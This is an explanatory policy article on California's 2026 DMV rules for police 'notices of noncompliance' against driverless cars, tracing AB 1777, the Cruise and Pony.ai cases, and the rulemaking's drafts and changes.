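# California's 2026 rules for police citations of driverless cars

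## Traffic tickets and driverless cars in California before the new rules

On April 28, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles (AVs), which California law defines as vehicles that can drive themselves without a human controlling or monitoring them. The rules include a form for police to fill in when a car with nobody at the wheel breaks a traffic law. Officers could issue this form, which the law calls a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", from July 1, 2026, according to the law firm Covington's briefing *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

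The California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says the notice lets police "cite AV companies" for moving violations, meaning breaches of traffic law by a vehicle in motion. "Cite" overstates it, because the notice is a report that carries no fine. The officer addresses it to the manufacturer (the company that builds the AV or equips it with the self-driving technology, and that holds the DMV permit). The manufacturer passes it to the DMV, which decides whether to act against the permit. A background paper for a legislative hearing in June, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), lists no specified penalties for a notice and contrasts it with the ticket a human driver gets.

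### What happens to a human driver

An officer who sees a driver run a red light writes a citation. The standard form, the Judicial Council of California's *Traffic/Nontraffic Notice to Appear* (2024), lists the law, the court and a deadline. By signing it, the driver promises to act by that deadline, without admitting guilt. The court later mails a notice of the amount due, which California courts call "bail".

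The driver can then pay the ticket or contest it, according to California Courts' *Traffic tickets in California*. Paying counts as a conviction. To contest the ticket, the driver can plead not guilty and ask for a trial, in person or in writing, and the judge convicts only on proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Ignoring the ticket can bring a late fee of up to $100 and a charge of failure to appear.

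Added charges make up most of the cost of a ticket. In a worked example from San Diego Superior Court, a red-light violation has a base fine of $100. Penalty assessments and a surcharge add $310, court operations $40, a conviction assessment $35 and night court $1, for a total of $486. Jalopnik's *Why A $100 Traffic Ticket In California Can Cost You Nearly $500* reports that a driver ticketed for a red light in April 2025 faced the same total, and that a $35 stop-sign ticket can cost up to $238.

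Then come the points. A conviction for speeding or running a red light adds one point to the driver's DMV record, where it stays for at least three years and can push up the price of insurance. Graver offences carry two, and a trivial mechanical fault such as an unlit licence plate carries none, as California DMV's *The Negligent Operator Treatment System (NOTS)* explains. The DMV responds in steps as the points add up. These are the thresholds that California DMV publishes for ordinary drivers:

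| DMV action | Points in 12 months | Points in 24 months | Points in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Notice of intent to suspend | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| One year's probation, including a six-month suspension | 4 | 6 | 8 |

A driver with four red-light convictions in a year owes nearly $2,000 and faces a six-month licence suspension. Another moving violation during probation leads to a further six-month suspension, and a driver who breaches probation a third time loses the licence for a year.

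All of this needs a person. Somebody has to sign the form, and the points have to go on somebody's licence.

An officer can leave a parking ticket on an empty vehicle, and the city or county agency that issued it handles it. Robotaxis, the AVs that carry paying passengers with no human driver, were therefore getting parking tickets well before 2026. InsideEVs, citing The Washington Post, reports that San Francisco parking officer Sterling Haywood found a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, in a street-cleaning zone. Haywood honked twice, and when the car didn't move, he put a $96 ticket on its window. Waymo said it always pays its parking tickets.

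California had also begun to hold car owners liable for one moving violation, speeding. AB 645 lets some cities use cameras to catch speeding cars and mail notices to their registered owners. Oakland started sending these notices in March 2026, according to the City of Oakland's *Detailed Explanation of Speed Tickets*. The state could therefore make owners liable for moving violations, but it needed a statute to do so, and AB 645 covers only speeding caught on camera. An officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn could not use it to cite the owner.

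### The empty driver's seat

Police departments held that without a human driver there was nobody to cite. In an internal memo obtained by reporters for NBC Bay Area's *Driverless cars immune from traffic tickets in California under current laws*, Bill Scott, then San Francisco's police chief, wrote that "no citation for a moving violation can be issued" for a car in driverless mode. Scott Smithmatungol, a police sergeant in nearby San Bruno, gave the same explanation after officers there stopped a Waymo in September 2025 (Har, 2025, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*).

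Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* points out that tying moving violations to the driver means the person who ran the light gets the ticket, not the friend who lent the car. That is a decent reason for the rule, but it doesn't apply to a robotaxi, because the company that owns or runs the car is also responsible for how it drives.

The Vehicle Code is less clear than the memo. Har paraphrased Smithmatungol as saying that police can ticket only a human driver or operator. Section 38750 of the code, the main AV statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), defines the operator of an AV as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Under this definition, a driverless car does have an operator.

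The person who engages the technology is probably not the rider. The DMV's 2018 regulations, set out in its *Order to Adopt*, define a passenger as someone who may summon the car or enter a destination but does not engage the technology. The same regulations describe a "remote operator", a licensed human outside the driver's seat who "engages and monitors" the vehicle and so seems a plausible candidate. The company does too, because Section 38750 also calls the manufacturer a "person", which means the word there is not limited to human beings.

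Other parts of the regulations support the police position. They define a "driver" as the natural person operating an AV when it is *not* in autonomous mode, so a car driving itself has no driver in that sense. The operator theory would also have been hard to apply at the roadside. An officer looking into an empty car cannot tell who engaged the system or from where, and if a corporation did, it has no driver's licence to put the points on.

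A prosecutor could use the definition to argue that driverless cars could be ticketed, so the law did not clearly make them immune. Scott's memo and Smithmatungol's explanation were police interpretations of the code and did not have the force of a court ruling. Experts in a 2023 California Insider article, *Driverless Cars in California Immune From Traffic Tickets Under Current Laws*, said only that such cars were "probably" immune. But officers follow the chief's memo when deciding whether to write a citation, so in practice driverless cars could not be ticketed in San Francisco.

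This problem did not arise when an AV had a test driver on board. The 2018 regulations require the test driver to obey the Vehicle Code whether or not the car is driving itself, except when necessary for safety, so the test driver was still responsible if the software ran a red light.

### Which cars the law treats as autonomous

How much the person in the driver's seat has to do depends on the car's level of automation. California uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could).

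A Level 2 system, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, steers and controls speed, but the human must watch the road at all times. California counts this as driver assistance, so the car is not an AV and its driver gets any ticket.

At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the human must take over when the system signals. Mercedes-Benz has approval for a Level 3 system that can be used during the day, at up to 40 miles per hour, on freeways and highways in and between several parts of the state. Whoever sits in the driver's seat is the "operator" under section 38750, even while the system is driving.

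A Level 4 car needs no human while it stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds, hours and weather in which it is designed and permitted to drive itself. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4. California's definition of an AV covers Levels 3, 4 and 5, but the problem with tickets arises only when the driver's seat is empty.

### Who regulates what

Three agencies share the oversight of robotaxis, and none of them patrols the streets.

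The DMV decides whether an AV may be on a public road. It issues one permit for testing with a driver, another for testing without one, and a deployment permit for offering the vehicles to the public.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. A company needs a CPUC permit to carry passengers in AVs, and must hold a DMV permit first, according to slides from SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. Waymo's robotaxi business runs under a CPUC charter-party certificate, which covers hired passenger transport. Waymo (2025) cited the certificate when it notified the commission of its service at San Francisco's airport.

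The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicle itself. It writes the national safety standards, oversees recalls and collects AV crash reports. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards. Under section 38750, NHTSA's regulations override California's where the two conflict. Under the 2018 rules, the DMV could immediately suspend the deployment of any vehicle with an open federal recall on its self-driving technology.

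When an empty car ran a red light, a police officer who saw it had no form for reporting it to the DMV, which had power over the permit but no officer of its own at the intersection.

According to California DMV (2026), 26 companies held permits to test with a driver on October 23, 2026, down from a peak of 58. As of November 5, six could test without a driver: AutoMo, Nuro, Tensor, Waymo, WeRide and Zoox. Mercedes-Benz, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox held deployment permits. Tesla's robotaxi subsidiary appears only on the list for testing with a driver, so any car it tests under that permit still has a person in the front seat whom police can cite.

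These lists contain little information about traffic volume. Waymo has accounted for most of the paid driverless traffic, and by September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly paper.

### The rules of 2012, 2014 and 2018

California built this system in stages, beginning with cars that always had someone in the driver's seat. In 2012 the Legislature passed SB 1298, by Senator Alex Padilla, which added section 38750 to the Vehicle Code. The section allowed companies to test AVs on public roads with a driver under certain conditions, and required the DMV to write regulations for testing and public use.

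The testing regulations took effect on September 16, 2014. A company had to register each car and each test driver with the state, put the drivers through a defensive-driving course and carry $5 million of insurance (Autoblog, 2014). A one-year permit for ten cars and twenty drivers cost $150; by 2018, the price was $3,600 for two years. Because every car had a trained human behind the wheel, police could still issue ordinary traffic tickets.

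California's rules on driverless testing and deployment date from April 2, 2018, according to Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*. To test without a driver, a company had to certify that its vehicles met Level 4 or 5 of driving automation. It also had to tell local authorities where and when it would test, keep a communication link to each car and train its remote operators. It could not charge for rides until it had a deployment permit. The rules excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more.

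The DMV foresaw that driverless cars would break traffic laws. Each company had to write a law enforcement interaction plan, which explained to police how to deal with the car in "traffic enforcement situations" and where to find its registration and insurance papers after "a collision or traffic violation". An officer could learn from the plan how to reach a remote operator, move the car safely off the road and look up its owner, but the regulations did not provide a citation for the officer to write.

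The earlier rules indirectly put the duty to obey traffic law on the company. An applicant for a deployment permit certified that its technology was "designed to detect and respond to roadway situations" in compliance with the Vehicle Code and local rules, except where safety required otherwise. Because this certification was about design, a single illegal turn did not obviously violate it, even though a human driver making the same turn would plainly break the law.

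If the DMV concluded that a company's cars were driving badly, its formal remedy was to suspend or revoke the permit. It had to give 15 days' written notice for a testing permit and 30 for a deployment permit, though it could act at once if it judged the vehicles unsafe. The regulations had no smaller penalty, such as a cap on the size of the fleet or a ban on night driving. A robotaxi company could therefore lose its permission to operate without any earlier penalty, whereas a human driver in California gets a fine, a point and two warning letters before losing a licence.

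## 2018 to 2024: robotaxi incidents and the law that created the notice

The DMV rarely used its power to suspend or revoke a permit. The California State Assembly paper lists action against only two AV companies, Pony.ai and Cruise.

In the first of these incidents, in October 2021, a test car from the robotaxi developer Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and the DMV swiftly revoked the company's permit. NHTSA investigated and found a software fault in which tiny rounding differences could make a diagnostic check wrongly report that the car's location data did not match. The self-driving system then shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately, and NHTSA accepted the fix for the three recalled cars. By late 2022 the DMV had reinstated the permit on condition that a safety driver ride in the car. The DMV also suspended the company a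 second time, over its test drivers, and Pony.ai has since moved its operations to China.

*AB 1777 (Ting)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of the bill that created the notice, called the lack of any smaller penalty an "all-or-nothing" approach.

### San Francisco's complaints

The pressure for a new law came mostly from San Francisco, where AV companies did most of their testing and carried most of their passengers. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a citywide commercial service. Its letter, which Sforza quoted, described 911 calls about driverless cars stopped in traffic lanes for minutes or hours. Callers also reported cars that signalled one way and moved the other, a Cruise car blocking a transit vehicle, and people driving on the sidewalk to get around a stalled AV.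 Many of the stops were on downtown streets, transit routes and the 12% of streets that account for more than 68% of the city's severe and fatal crashes.

The authority thought the true number of stops was much higher, because most happened late at night when few people were around to call. That is plausible, but the authority was also using the letter to argue its side in a permit dispute, and a log of 911 calls doesn't show how many miles the cars drove without trouble.

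The state had little data of its own. The DMV required reports of collisions and "disengagements" (the self-driving system switching off, or a human taking over from it) only for cars on testing permits. According to Sforza, companies did not consider disengagements reportable when no one was in the car, and the DMV received no reports of the incidents described in San Francisco's letter.

The San Francisco Fire Department kept better records. Its deputy chief of operations, Darius Luttropp, told a Senate hearing in June 2024 that members had filed almost 100 written reports in 2023 of driverless cars interfering with emergency operations (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation*, 2024). He said that firefighters could not tell whether a stopped car was about to move, so somebody had to stand in front of it instead of fighting the fire, and that dispatchers who called a company's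 first-responder line sometimes got voicemail. The department does not issue phones to its firefighters, he said, and some of them had to lean in through a car's window to hear a remote adviser over its speaker.

Individual incidents made the news. In February 2023, a Waymo nearly rolled over a fire hose in use at an explosion and fire. The San Francisco news site Mission Local published a picture of a police officer shouting at the car. That June, a Cruise car stopped in the middle of a road and blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. A year later, by Luttropp's count, the city was sending the companies about 20 messages a day asking them to keep their cars away from an emergency.

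A traffic ticket would have solved few of these problems, because it reaches the company after the event and so would not have moved a car off a fire hose. Some complaints were about driving that police would normally cite, and Sforza mentions AVs that drove away from officers who had stopped them. But police were not writing moving violations for empty cars, so they had no ticket records showing how often the cars ran red lights or made illegal turns.

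### The Cruise case

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to run a commercial service around the clock in San Francisco. Within days Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire truck that had its emergency lights on.

The collision may have put Cruise in breach of its permit, since the company had certified that its cars could follow the rules of the road. The DMV took no formal action, but it held talks with Cruise, which voluntarily cut its San Francisco fleet by half. If Cruise had refused, the DMV would have had to choose between stopping the whole service and letting it continue unchanged.

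On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, causing serious injuries. Cruise later settled with the victim for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Randy Chinn, the consultant who wrote most of the Senate analyses collected in CalMatters' *AB 1777* (2024).

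Cruise showed regulators a video of the crash but allegedly paused it before the dragging began. The DMV and the CPUC believed that Cruise had misled them and suspended its permits. (The California State Assembly paper uses both "revoked" and "suspended" for the DMV's action; Chinn wrote "suspended".) Cruise admitted to poor leadership and an "us-versus-them mentality" towards regulators. It never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service.

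Phil Ting and Chinn drew opposite lessons from the case. Ting, the San Francisco assemblymember who wrote AB 1777, told the Senate hearing that the DMV had "acted immediately" and could do the same to any other company "tomorrow". Chinn wrote that the DMV "has not been an active regulator in the AV space". Ting's description fits the DMV's response in October, but by then the agency was reacting to a misleading video as well as a crash. In August, when the only problem was bad driving, it had let Cruise choose its own penalty.

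### Tickets for manufacturers

Ting introduced AB 1777 on January 3, 2024. An early version added new certifications to the permit application, including one that the car could obey geofencing messages, which tell an AV to stay out of an area. The April 16 version went much further. Police would cite the manufacturer if an AV broke a traffic law with nobody in the driver's seat, or with somebody in the seat while the car was driving itself. They would cite the person in the seat only if the self-driving technology was off.

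The company could contest the citation, and within 60 days of a conviction it would have to fix the technical error behind the violation. The same version would have let the DMV restrict the areas, hours, road types and weather in which a company's cars could drive, as well as their speed.

Sforza found gaps in this plan. The April text did not make clear how licence points would apply to an AV or say what would happen to a company that missed the 60-day deadline. Given the manufacturer's certification about the rules of the road, a single citable offence would "in theory" prove a permit violation. Taken literally, one illegal turn could have put a company's whole business at risk. Sforza also suggested letting the DMV cap fleet sizes, as Cruise had voluntarily done with its own.

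The Legislature instead removed the intermediate restrictions. The May 16 text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024) keeps the citations and the 60-day duty but omits the restrictions and an earlier requirement that an outside body check how AVs respond to sirens and emergency lights. Cost may have been one reason. The DMV had told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would need $1.25 million for a computer system, $350,000 a year to maintain it and $700,000 a year for the siren checks, when its main fund was heading for insolvency. In the 2026 rules, the DMV gave itself the power to impose intermediate restrictions.

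The Assembly passed the May version by 72 votes to 0. By August 6, according to LegiScan, the bill also no longer contained the 60-day duty or the requirements for collision and quarterly reports. The DMV now estimated its costs at a single sum of about $115,000. The bill still included the citations, which police could send by mail.

At the Senate hearing in June, Senator Bob Archuleta asked Ting how many violations a company could have before it lost the right to operate: "three strikes, four strikes?" Ting said the bill had no such system. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so a single error could produce three strikes in a day. The points system for human drivers does not have this problem because drivers get points only for their own mistakes. Ting wanted companies to be cited but also to have time to correct the fault across the fleet.

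### The Judicial Council's objections

The July 1 version of the bill would have sent manufacturers' citations to traffic court. The Judicial Council, which runs California's state courts, opposed it on August 2. Cory Jasperson, the council's director of governmental affairs, explained why in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee, published with a later letter as *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* (2024). The council agreed that the state needed to hold manufacturers accountable but considered traffic court "not operationally viable" for the purpose.

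The Legislature could have kept a financial penalty by letting an agency such as the DMV impose a civil fine, without a criminal charge or traffic court. The council's objections to traffic court apply to such a fine, some more than others.

Its first objection was that the penalties for traffic violations are designed for individuals. A driver who fails to appear or pay can face additional fines, then collection, then a suspended licence. This would not rule out a civil fine for AV companies, because the law creating it could set suitable amounts and late charges.

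The council also worried that a court might start penalising a manufacturer for not responding to a citation before the manufacturer had received it. Delivery would depend on the DMV having the right address. Jasperson conceded that the DMV probably would have it for makers of fully autonomous vehicles, but was less sure about vehicles with "autonomous features". A robotaxi company has to apply to the DMV for its permit, so the DMV has its address. If delivery were a problem, it would also defeat a civil fine and the notice of noncompliance, which the manufacturer has to receive before it can pass it on to the DMV.

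Courts usually collect unpaid fines by garnishing wages, intercepting tax refunds or taking money from bank accounts. Jasperson also wrote that these methods, like licence suspension, were "not clearly applicable to manufacturers". A company has no wages to garnish or driver's licence to suspend, but it does have bank accounts, and Jasperson didn't explain why a court could not take money from them. An agency limited to the courts' collection methods might also struggle, but the DMV controls the company's permit, and the Legislature could have made payment a condition of keeping it. The law would have had to state this condition expressly for deployment permits, because they do not expire and the DMV could not refuse to renew them.

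The council's last objection was that a court case is a slow way to tell a manufacturer that its AV is malfunctioning, which the council assumed was why an AV would break a traffic law. In the meantime, the car could repeat the error, and the court could accumulate citations and unpaid fines. Part of this objection also applies to civil fines, since a company could take time to appeal and a fine does not repair software. But an agency could send the report immediately and decide on the fine later, much as a human driver gets a ticket at the roadside and a verdict weeks afterwards.

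The assumption about malfunctions is also doubtful. If engineers program a car to stop in a traffic lane to pick up passengers, it is working as they intended. The company already knows about the violation but may need a reason to change the program.

None of the four objections rules out a well-designed fine from the DMV. The council asked the Legislature for an administrative process through the DMV, not for an end to the penalty, and offered to withdraw its opposition if the bill took the citations away from the traffic courts.

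### The amendments of August 23

Ting amended the bill on August 23, eight days before the end of the session. The new text replaced the citations with the notice of noncompliance. It also dropped a requirement the industry disliked, that each car signal to people 50 feet away whether its self-driving system was disabled. Chinn wrote that the changes came "at the request of the Administration", meaning Governor Gavin Newsom's. On August 28 Jasperson withdrew the council's opposition because the bill no longer involved the courts.

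The amendments removed both the courts and the fine, but the council's objections explain only the removal of the courts. Ting gave Mission Local his reasons for removing the fine. He argued that tickets would become a cost of doing business for billion-dollar companies, and that the DMV needed data about what was going wrong on the streets. "I am not doing this so I can fine the companies," he said. He also pointed out that three points might take a human driver off the road but would not put a company out of business, though the notice has no such threshold either.

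The argument that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business is persuasive for a $486 red-light ticket but much weaker for a larger fine designed for companies. Calls for fines continued after the bill.

In a statement that Chinn quoted, Ting added that a notice could get a violation corrected faster than a legal process could. He also wanted to leave the DMV and the California Highway Patrol free to adapt their rules as the technology changed.

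Chinn was sceptical. The amended bill set no deadline for the DMV's rules, and "if history is any guide, it could take several years." It also did not specify whether the public could see the notices. Public access would have helped reporters and city governments follow what the cars were doing.

### Supporters and opponents

The amendments changed the list of opponents. Chinn's analyses give the registered positions as of August 12 and August 29, before and after the tickets disappeared:

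| Organisation | August 12, 2024 | August 29, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| City and County of San Francisco, its fire department and its transport agency | Support | Support |
| San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance | Support | Support |
| Consumer Attorneys of California | Support | Oppose |
| Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association | Oppose | Oppose |
| Tesla, Gatik, Kodiak, Waabi and the California Trucking Association | Oppose | Not listed |
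| Judicial Council | Oppose | Not listed |
| Teamsters | Not listed (opposed in June) | Oppose |
| California Professional Firefighters | Not listed | Oppose |
| California Federation of Labor Unions and two transport unions | Not listed | Oppose |
| Consumer Federation of California | Not listed | Oppose |

The AV companies had objected mainly to the equipment. At the June hearing, Renée Gibson of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that vehicle design was a federal matter and criticised the mandatory voice device and the 50-foot signal, but did not mention the citations. Tesla complained of "a second set of road rules and equipment requirements" and warned of cybersecurity risks. Gatik, Kodiak, Waabi and the truckers' association had said in June that they would drop their opposition once they saw the agreed amendments in print, so the removal of the citations does not fully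 explain why they left the list of opponents.

San Francisco's agencies supported the bill throughout, although they had wanted the tickets. Luttropp had told senators in June that mailed citations would close "an important regulatory gap". The city still got the emergency provisions it needed. Aaron Peskin, then president of the Board of Supervisors and a critic of the industry, told Mission Local that the change was "disappointing" but a step in the right direction, because the state would at last collect some data.

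The fire department and the firefighters' union ended up on opposite sides. The California Professional Firefighters and most of the labour groups appeared among the opponents only after the amendments. In Chinn's summary, the opponents argued that a human driver could be fined for a violation while an AV company would only get a notice, and that this unfairness outweighed the improvements for emergency crews. Peter Finn of the Teamsters said, "I bet everyday Californians wish" they got a courtesy note instead of a ticket. The Teamsters represent commercial drivers, so they have a reason to oppose driverless vehicles whatever the penalties. They had already opposed the June version, saying that it did too little for safety. The Consumer Attorneys are better evidence that the amendments lost the bill support, since they switched from supporting it to opposing it when the tickets were removed.

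No police organisation appears on either list. Sforza recorded only that the San Francisco police considered it an "open question" whether they could cite an AV, and whom they would cite. Ting said in June that he was still working with law enforcement on the best approach, and he consulted the California Highway Patrol before the August amendments.

The Senate passed the bill 23 to 9 on August 30, according to Plural Policy's *AB 1777* (2024). The Assembly, which had passed it unanimously in May, accepted the Senate's changes the next day, 41 to 1. A bill needs at least 41 votes to pass in the 80-seat chamber. Newsom signed it on September 27.

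### What the law says

AB 1777 added two main sections to the Vehicle Code. Section 38751 covers emergencies and addresses most of the fire department's complaints. A company must fit its cars with a two-way voice device and have a remote human operator answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. An official can also send an "emergency geofencing message", after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

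The notice is in section 38752, which has five short subdivisions. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) gives the full text.

**Subdivision (a)** defines the notice. It comes from a peace officer, the California term for police officers, sheriff's deputies, highway patrol officers and others with similar powers. It must state how an AV that was driving itself allegedly violated the Vehicle Code, or a local traffic ordinance adopted under it, and give the date, time, location and licence plate number. These are minimum contents, so the DMV could ask for more.

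This definition does not require the driver's seat to be empty. Chinn wrote that the bill applied only to Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles. That is consistent with section 38751, which covers only AVs without a human operator on board, according to AGORA's copy of the act. But section 38752 has no such limit. Its wording would apparently let an officer send Mercedes-Benz a notice about a Level 3 car, even though that car has a human operator who could get an ordinary ticket.

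Under subdivision (b), an officer "may" issue a notice "upon observing" an alleged violation. The officer can therefore choose not to issue one. The word "observing" seems to rule out a notice based only on a bystander's video.

Subdivision (c) requires the manufacturer to give the notice to the DMV within 72 hours after an officer issues it, unless the DMV sets a different time limit. The DMV must provide a way to submit it. *Public Safety To Improve When Autonomous Vehicles Operate On CA Streets*, a press release by the Office of Assemblymember Phil Ting, describes the 72 hours as starting when the company receives the notice. Under the statute, they start when the officer issues it, so the company has less time if the notice sits in an empty car.

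The section does not require the officer to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to submit a notice it received. The section sets no penalty for a company that fails to do so. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that critics raised this omission when the law passed, along with the lack of any stated consequence for receiving a notice.

Subdivision (d) protects the manufacturer by providing that a notice does not "create a presumption that the autonomous vehicle is unsafe", so the DMV cannot treat one alleged red-light violation as enough to show that a car is dangerous. This largely removes the risk Sforza saw in April, that any citable offence might count as proof of a permit violation. The DMV can still consider notices as evidence, and Ting's office expected it to use them to spot repeated problems and adjust permits.

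The second protection is that the manufacturer can still contest the officer's allegations, including whether the violation happened. The August 6 version would have handled these disputes under the Vehicle Code's existing procedures for citations. Section 38752 does not specify who hears a dispute, the deadline for hearing it, or the standard of proof. Because a notice carries no fine, a company would contest one mainly to stop it from counting against its permit.

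Under subdivision (e), the whole section could not take effect, and police could not issue notices, until the DMV adopted regulations for them. Section 38751 had a fixed starting date of July 1, 2026, and Ting's press release gave that date for the whole bill, but the Legislature set no date for the notice. AB 1777 also deleted an expired deadline, January 1, 2015, from the part of section 38750 that requires the DMV to write AV regulations, and did not set a new one.

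## August 2024 to April 2026: how the DMV wrote and adopted the rules

Chinn had warned that the DMV could take several years to write its rules for the notice. The DMV took 19 months from Newsom's signature. It was already rewriting its AV rules when the bill passed and could add the notice to that package, which probably helped.

Most of the dates below come from the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), in which the agency explains what it changed during the rulemaking and why. The rest come from the California State Assembly paper.

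| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 30, 2024 | The DMV publishes an informal draft |
| October 14, 2024 | Public workshop on the draft |
| April 25, 2025 | Formal proposal, with comments open until June 9 |
| June 10, 2025 | Public hearing in San Francisco |
| December 3, 2025 | First revised text, with comments open until December 18 |
| January 21, 2026 | Second revised text, with comments open until February 5 |
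| April 28, 2026 | Adoption |

### The informal draft

The DMV published its first draft on the day the Senate passed AB 1777. California DMV's *Potential Draft Regulatory Language* is undated but appears to be the part of that draft that deals with testing. In an introductory note, the DMV described it as "intended only to encourage public feedback". It lacks the provision for a notice of noncompliance that later versions have between the section on hard braking and the sections on information requests. The bill was not yet law, so the DMV had no reason to include that provision.

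The draft already let the DMV restrict a permit instead of suspending it, a power the Legislature had removed from AB 1777 in May. It also let the agency send a company a Preliminary Information Notice to ask for the basic facts of an incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if the incident was urgent. The DMV's examples of urgent incidents included "running through a red light". The agency could also ask for a fuller account within ten days through a Request for Information. It could send either one in response to a report from a local agency or a member of the public, or a post on a public website.

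The DMV was planning to make companies explain red-light violations when it still had no form for police to report them. Under this draft, an officer could have written to the agency about a robotaxi, but the report would have had no more standing than one from anyone else.

By the October workshop, Newsom had signed AB 1777, and the DMV also had to write rules for the notice.

### The proposal of April 2025

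The formal proposal included the notice twice, in matching sections for cars with testing permits and deployment permits. California DMV's *Express Terms*, the proposed text for deployed cars, added fairly little to the statute. It introduced the form, OL 325, and let manufacturers send it to the DMV through a website or by email. The 72-hour period still began when the officer issued the notice.

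The DMV added a "priority review", which an officer could mark on the form if the car's driving gave reasonable grounds to think other people were in danger. This cut the company's deadline from 72 hours to 24. The DMV could also ask the company for data, such as the car's speed, braking and steering commands, and video of the traffic stop. In a separate clause, the DMV noted that it could restrict, suspend or revoke the permit.

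The proposal did not explain how the officer would get the notice to the company. An officer could have left the form under the empty robotaxi's wiper or mailed it to the company's head office, and either would seem to have satisfied the text. But the company's deadline would have been running before the notice arrived. A notice mailed on a Friday could be overdue before anyone at the company opened it, and a priority notice sent by mail would almost certainly have arrived late.

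Vehicle and technology manufacturers, privacy and consumer advocates, and local transport agencies attended the June hearing, according to the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025). The statement does not list the police, who would have to fill in the form, though they may have sent written comments.

### The San Bruno stop

In September 2025, while the DMV was revising the proposal, police in San Bruno stopped the Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn and let it go without a citation. News reports by Har and Jalopnik brought the problem to a much wider audience than the AB 1777 hearings had.

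By then AB 1777 had been law for a year. There was a draft form for reporting this kind of turn, but officers could not use it until the DMV adopted the rules. If the April text had been in force, the San Bruno officers could have reported the violation, though they would have had to decide for themselves where to leave the form.

### What the December 2025 revision changed

The DMV rewrote the notice sections on December 3, and it took many of the changes from manufacturers' comments. The table compares the April proposal with the December text for deployed cars and includes the agency's stated reasons for the changes.

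| Point | April 2025 | December 2025 | Who asked, or the DMV's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | July 1, 2026 | No reason given |
| Company's deadline | 72 hours from issue, or 24 for priority review | 72 hours from receipt, or 24 for priority review | Manufacturers |
| Delivery at a traffic stop | Not specified | Officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or hands it to a company representative | Manufacturers |
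| Delivery without a traffic stop | Not specified | Officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours | To fill a gap in the proposal |
| Officer's identity | Not specified | Officer states name and department at a traffic stop | Unnamed commenters |
| Place of the violation | "Location" | Form asks for the road and GPS coordinates | To help the DMV find the exact spot |
| Extra data from the company | DMV may "request" it | DMV may "require" it | No reason given |
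| Action against the permit | Clause listing the DMV's options | No such clause | Other sections already cover it |

The DMV did not explain why it chose July 1, but it probably did so because AB 1777 had already set that date for its emergency provisions. Companies and police could then prepare for both at once.

Manufacturers pointed out that they might not see a notice for some time, particularly if police mailed it, and asked for the 72-hour deadline to start when they received the notice. The California DMV agreed, as section 38752 allowed it to.

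California DMV wrote in its final statement that a manufacturer that never receives a notice has not broken the rule. That is fair to the company, which cannot forward a form it doesn't have. But at a traffic stop the officer puts the notice in the car, and the DMV's December text does not require the officer to send the agency a copy. If a passenger took the form, the DMV might never learn that an officer had issued it, and nobody would have violated the regulation. The agency answered that companies must keep their contact details accurate and the place for notices accessible.

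The DMV's documents are unclear about whether police have to send it anything. In its December explanation, the DMV says both the manufacturer and the officer must submit the contents of the form. The text published with that explanation requires this of the officer only when there was no traffic stop, for example if the officer saw a car run a light but could not pull it over. The final statement's discussion of the deadline mentions only the manufacturer.

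The California State Assembly paper, written in June 2026, states without exception that police do not have to give the DMV a copy. If the adopted rule kept the wording of the revised drafts, this is true of traffic stops but not of the other cases. If officers had to send a copy after every stop, the DMV could easily check that companies were forwarding their notices.

The DMV also changed some of the wording on form OL 325 to make it easier for officers. "Fall Back Ready User" became "Human Driver", and "Not present in the vehicle" became "No Human Driver". The April proposal had defined a fallback-ready user as a person in the driver's seat who can take over when the system fails or prompts them to, such as someone in a Level 3 Mercedes-Benz. The DMV therefore evidently expected some notices to concern cars with a person at the wheel, although Chinn had written that the bill applied only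 to Levels 4 and 5.

The DMV removed the clause on restricting, suspending or revoking a permit because it thought the clause duplicated other sections. The removal probably had no legal effect, but the clause was the only sentence in the notice section that explained what a notice could lead to. In June 2026 the Assembly committee's staff, who had followed these rules closely, still found it "unclear what, if any, actions DMV may take".

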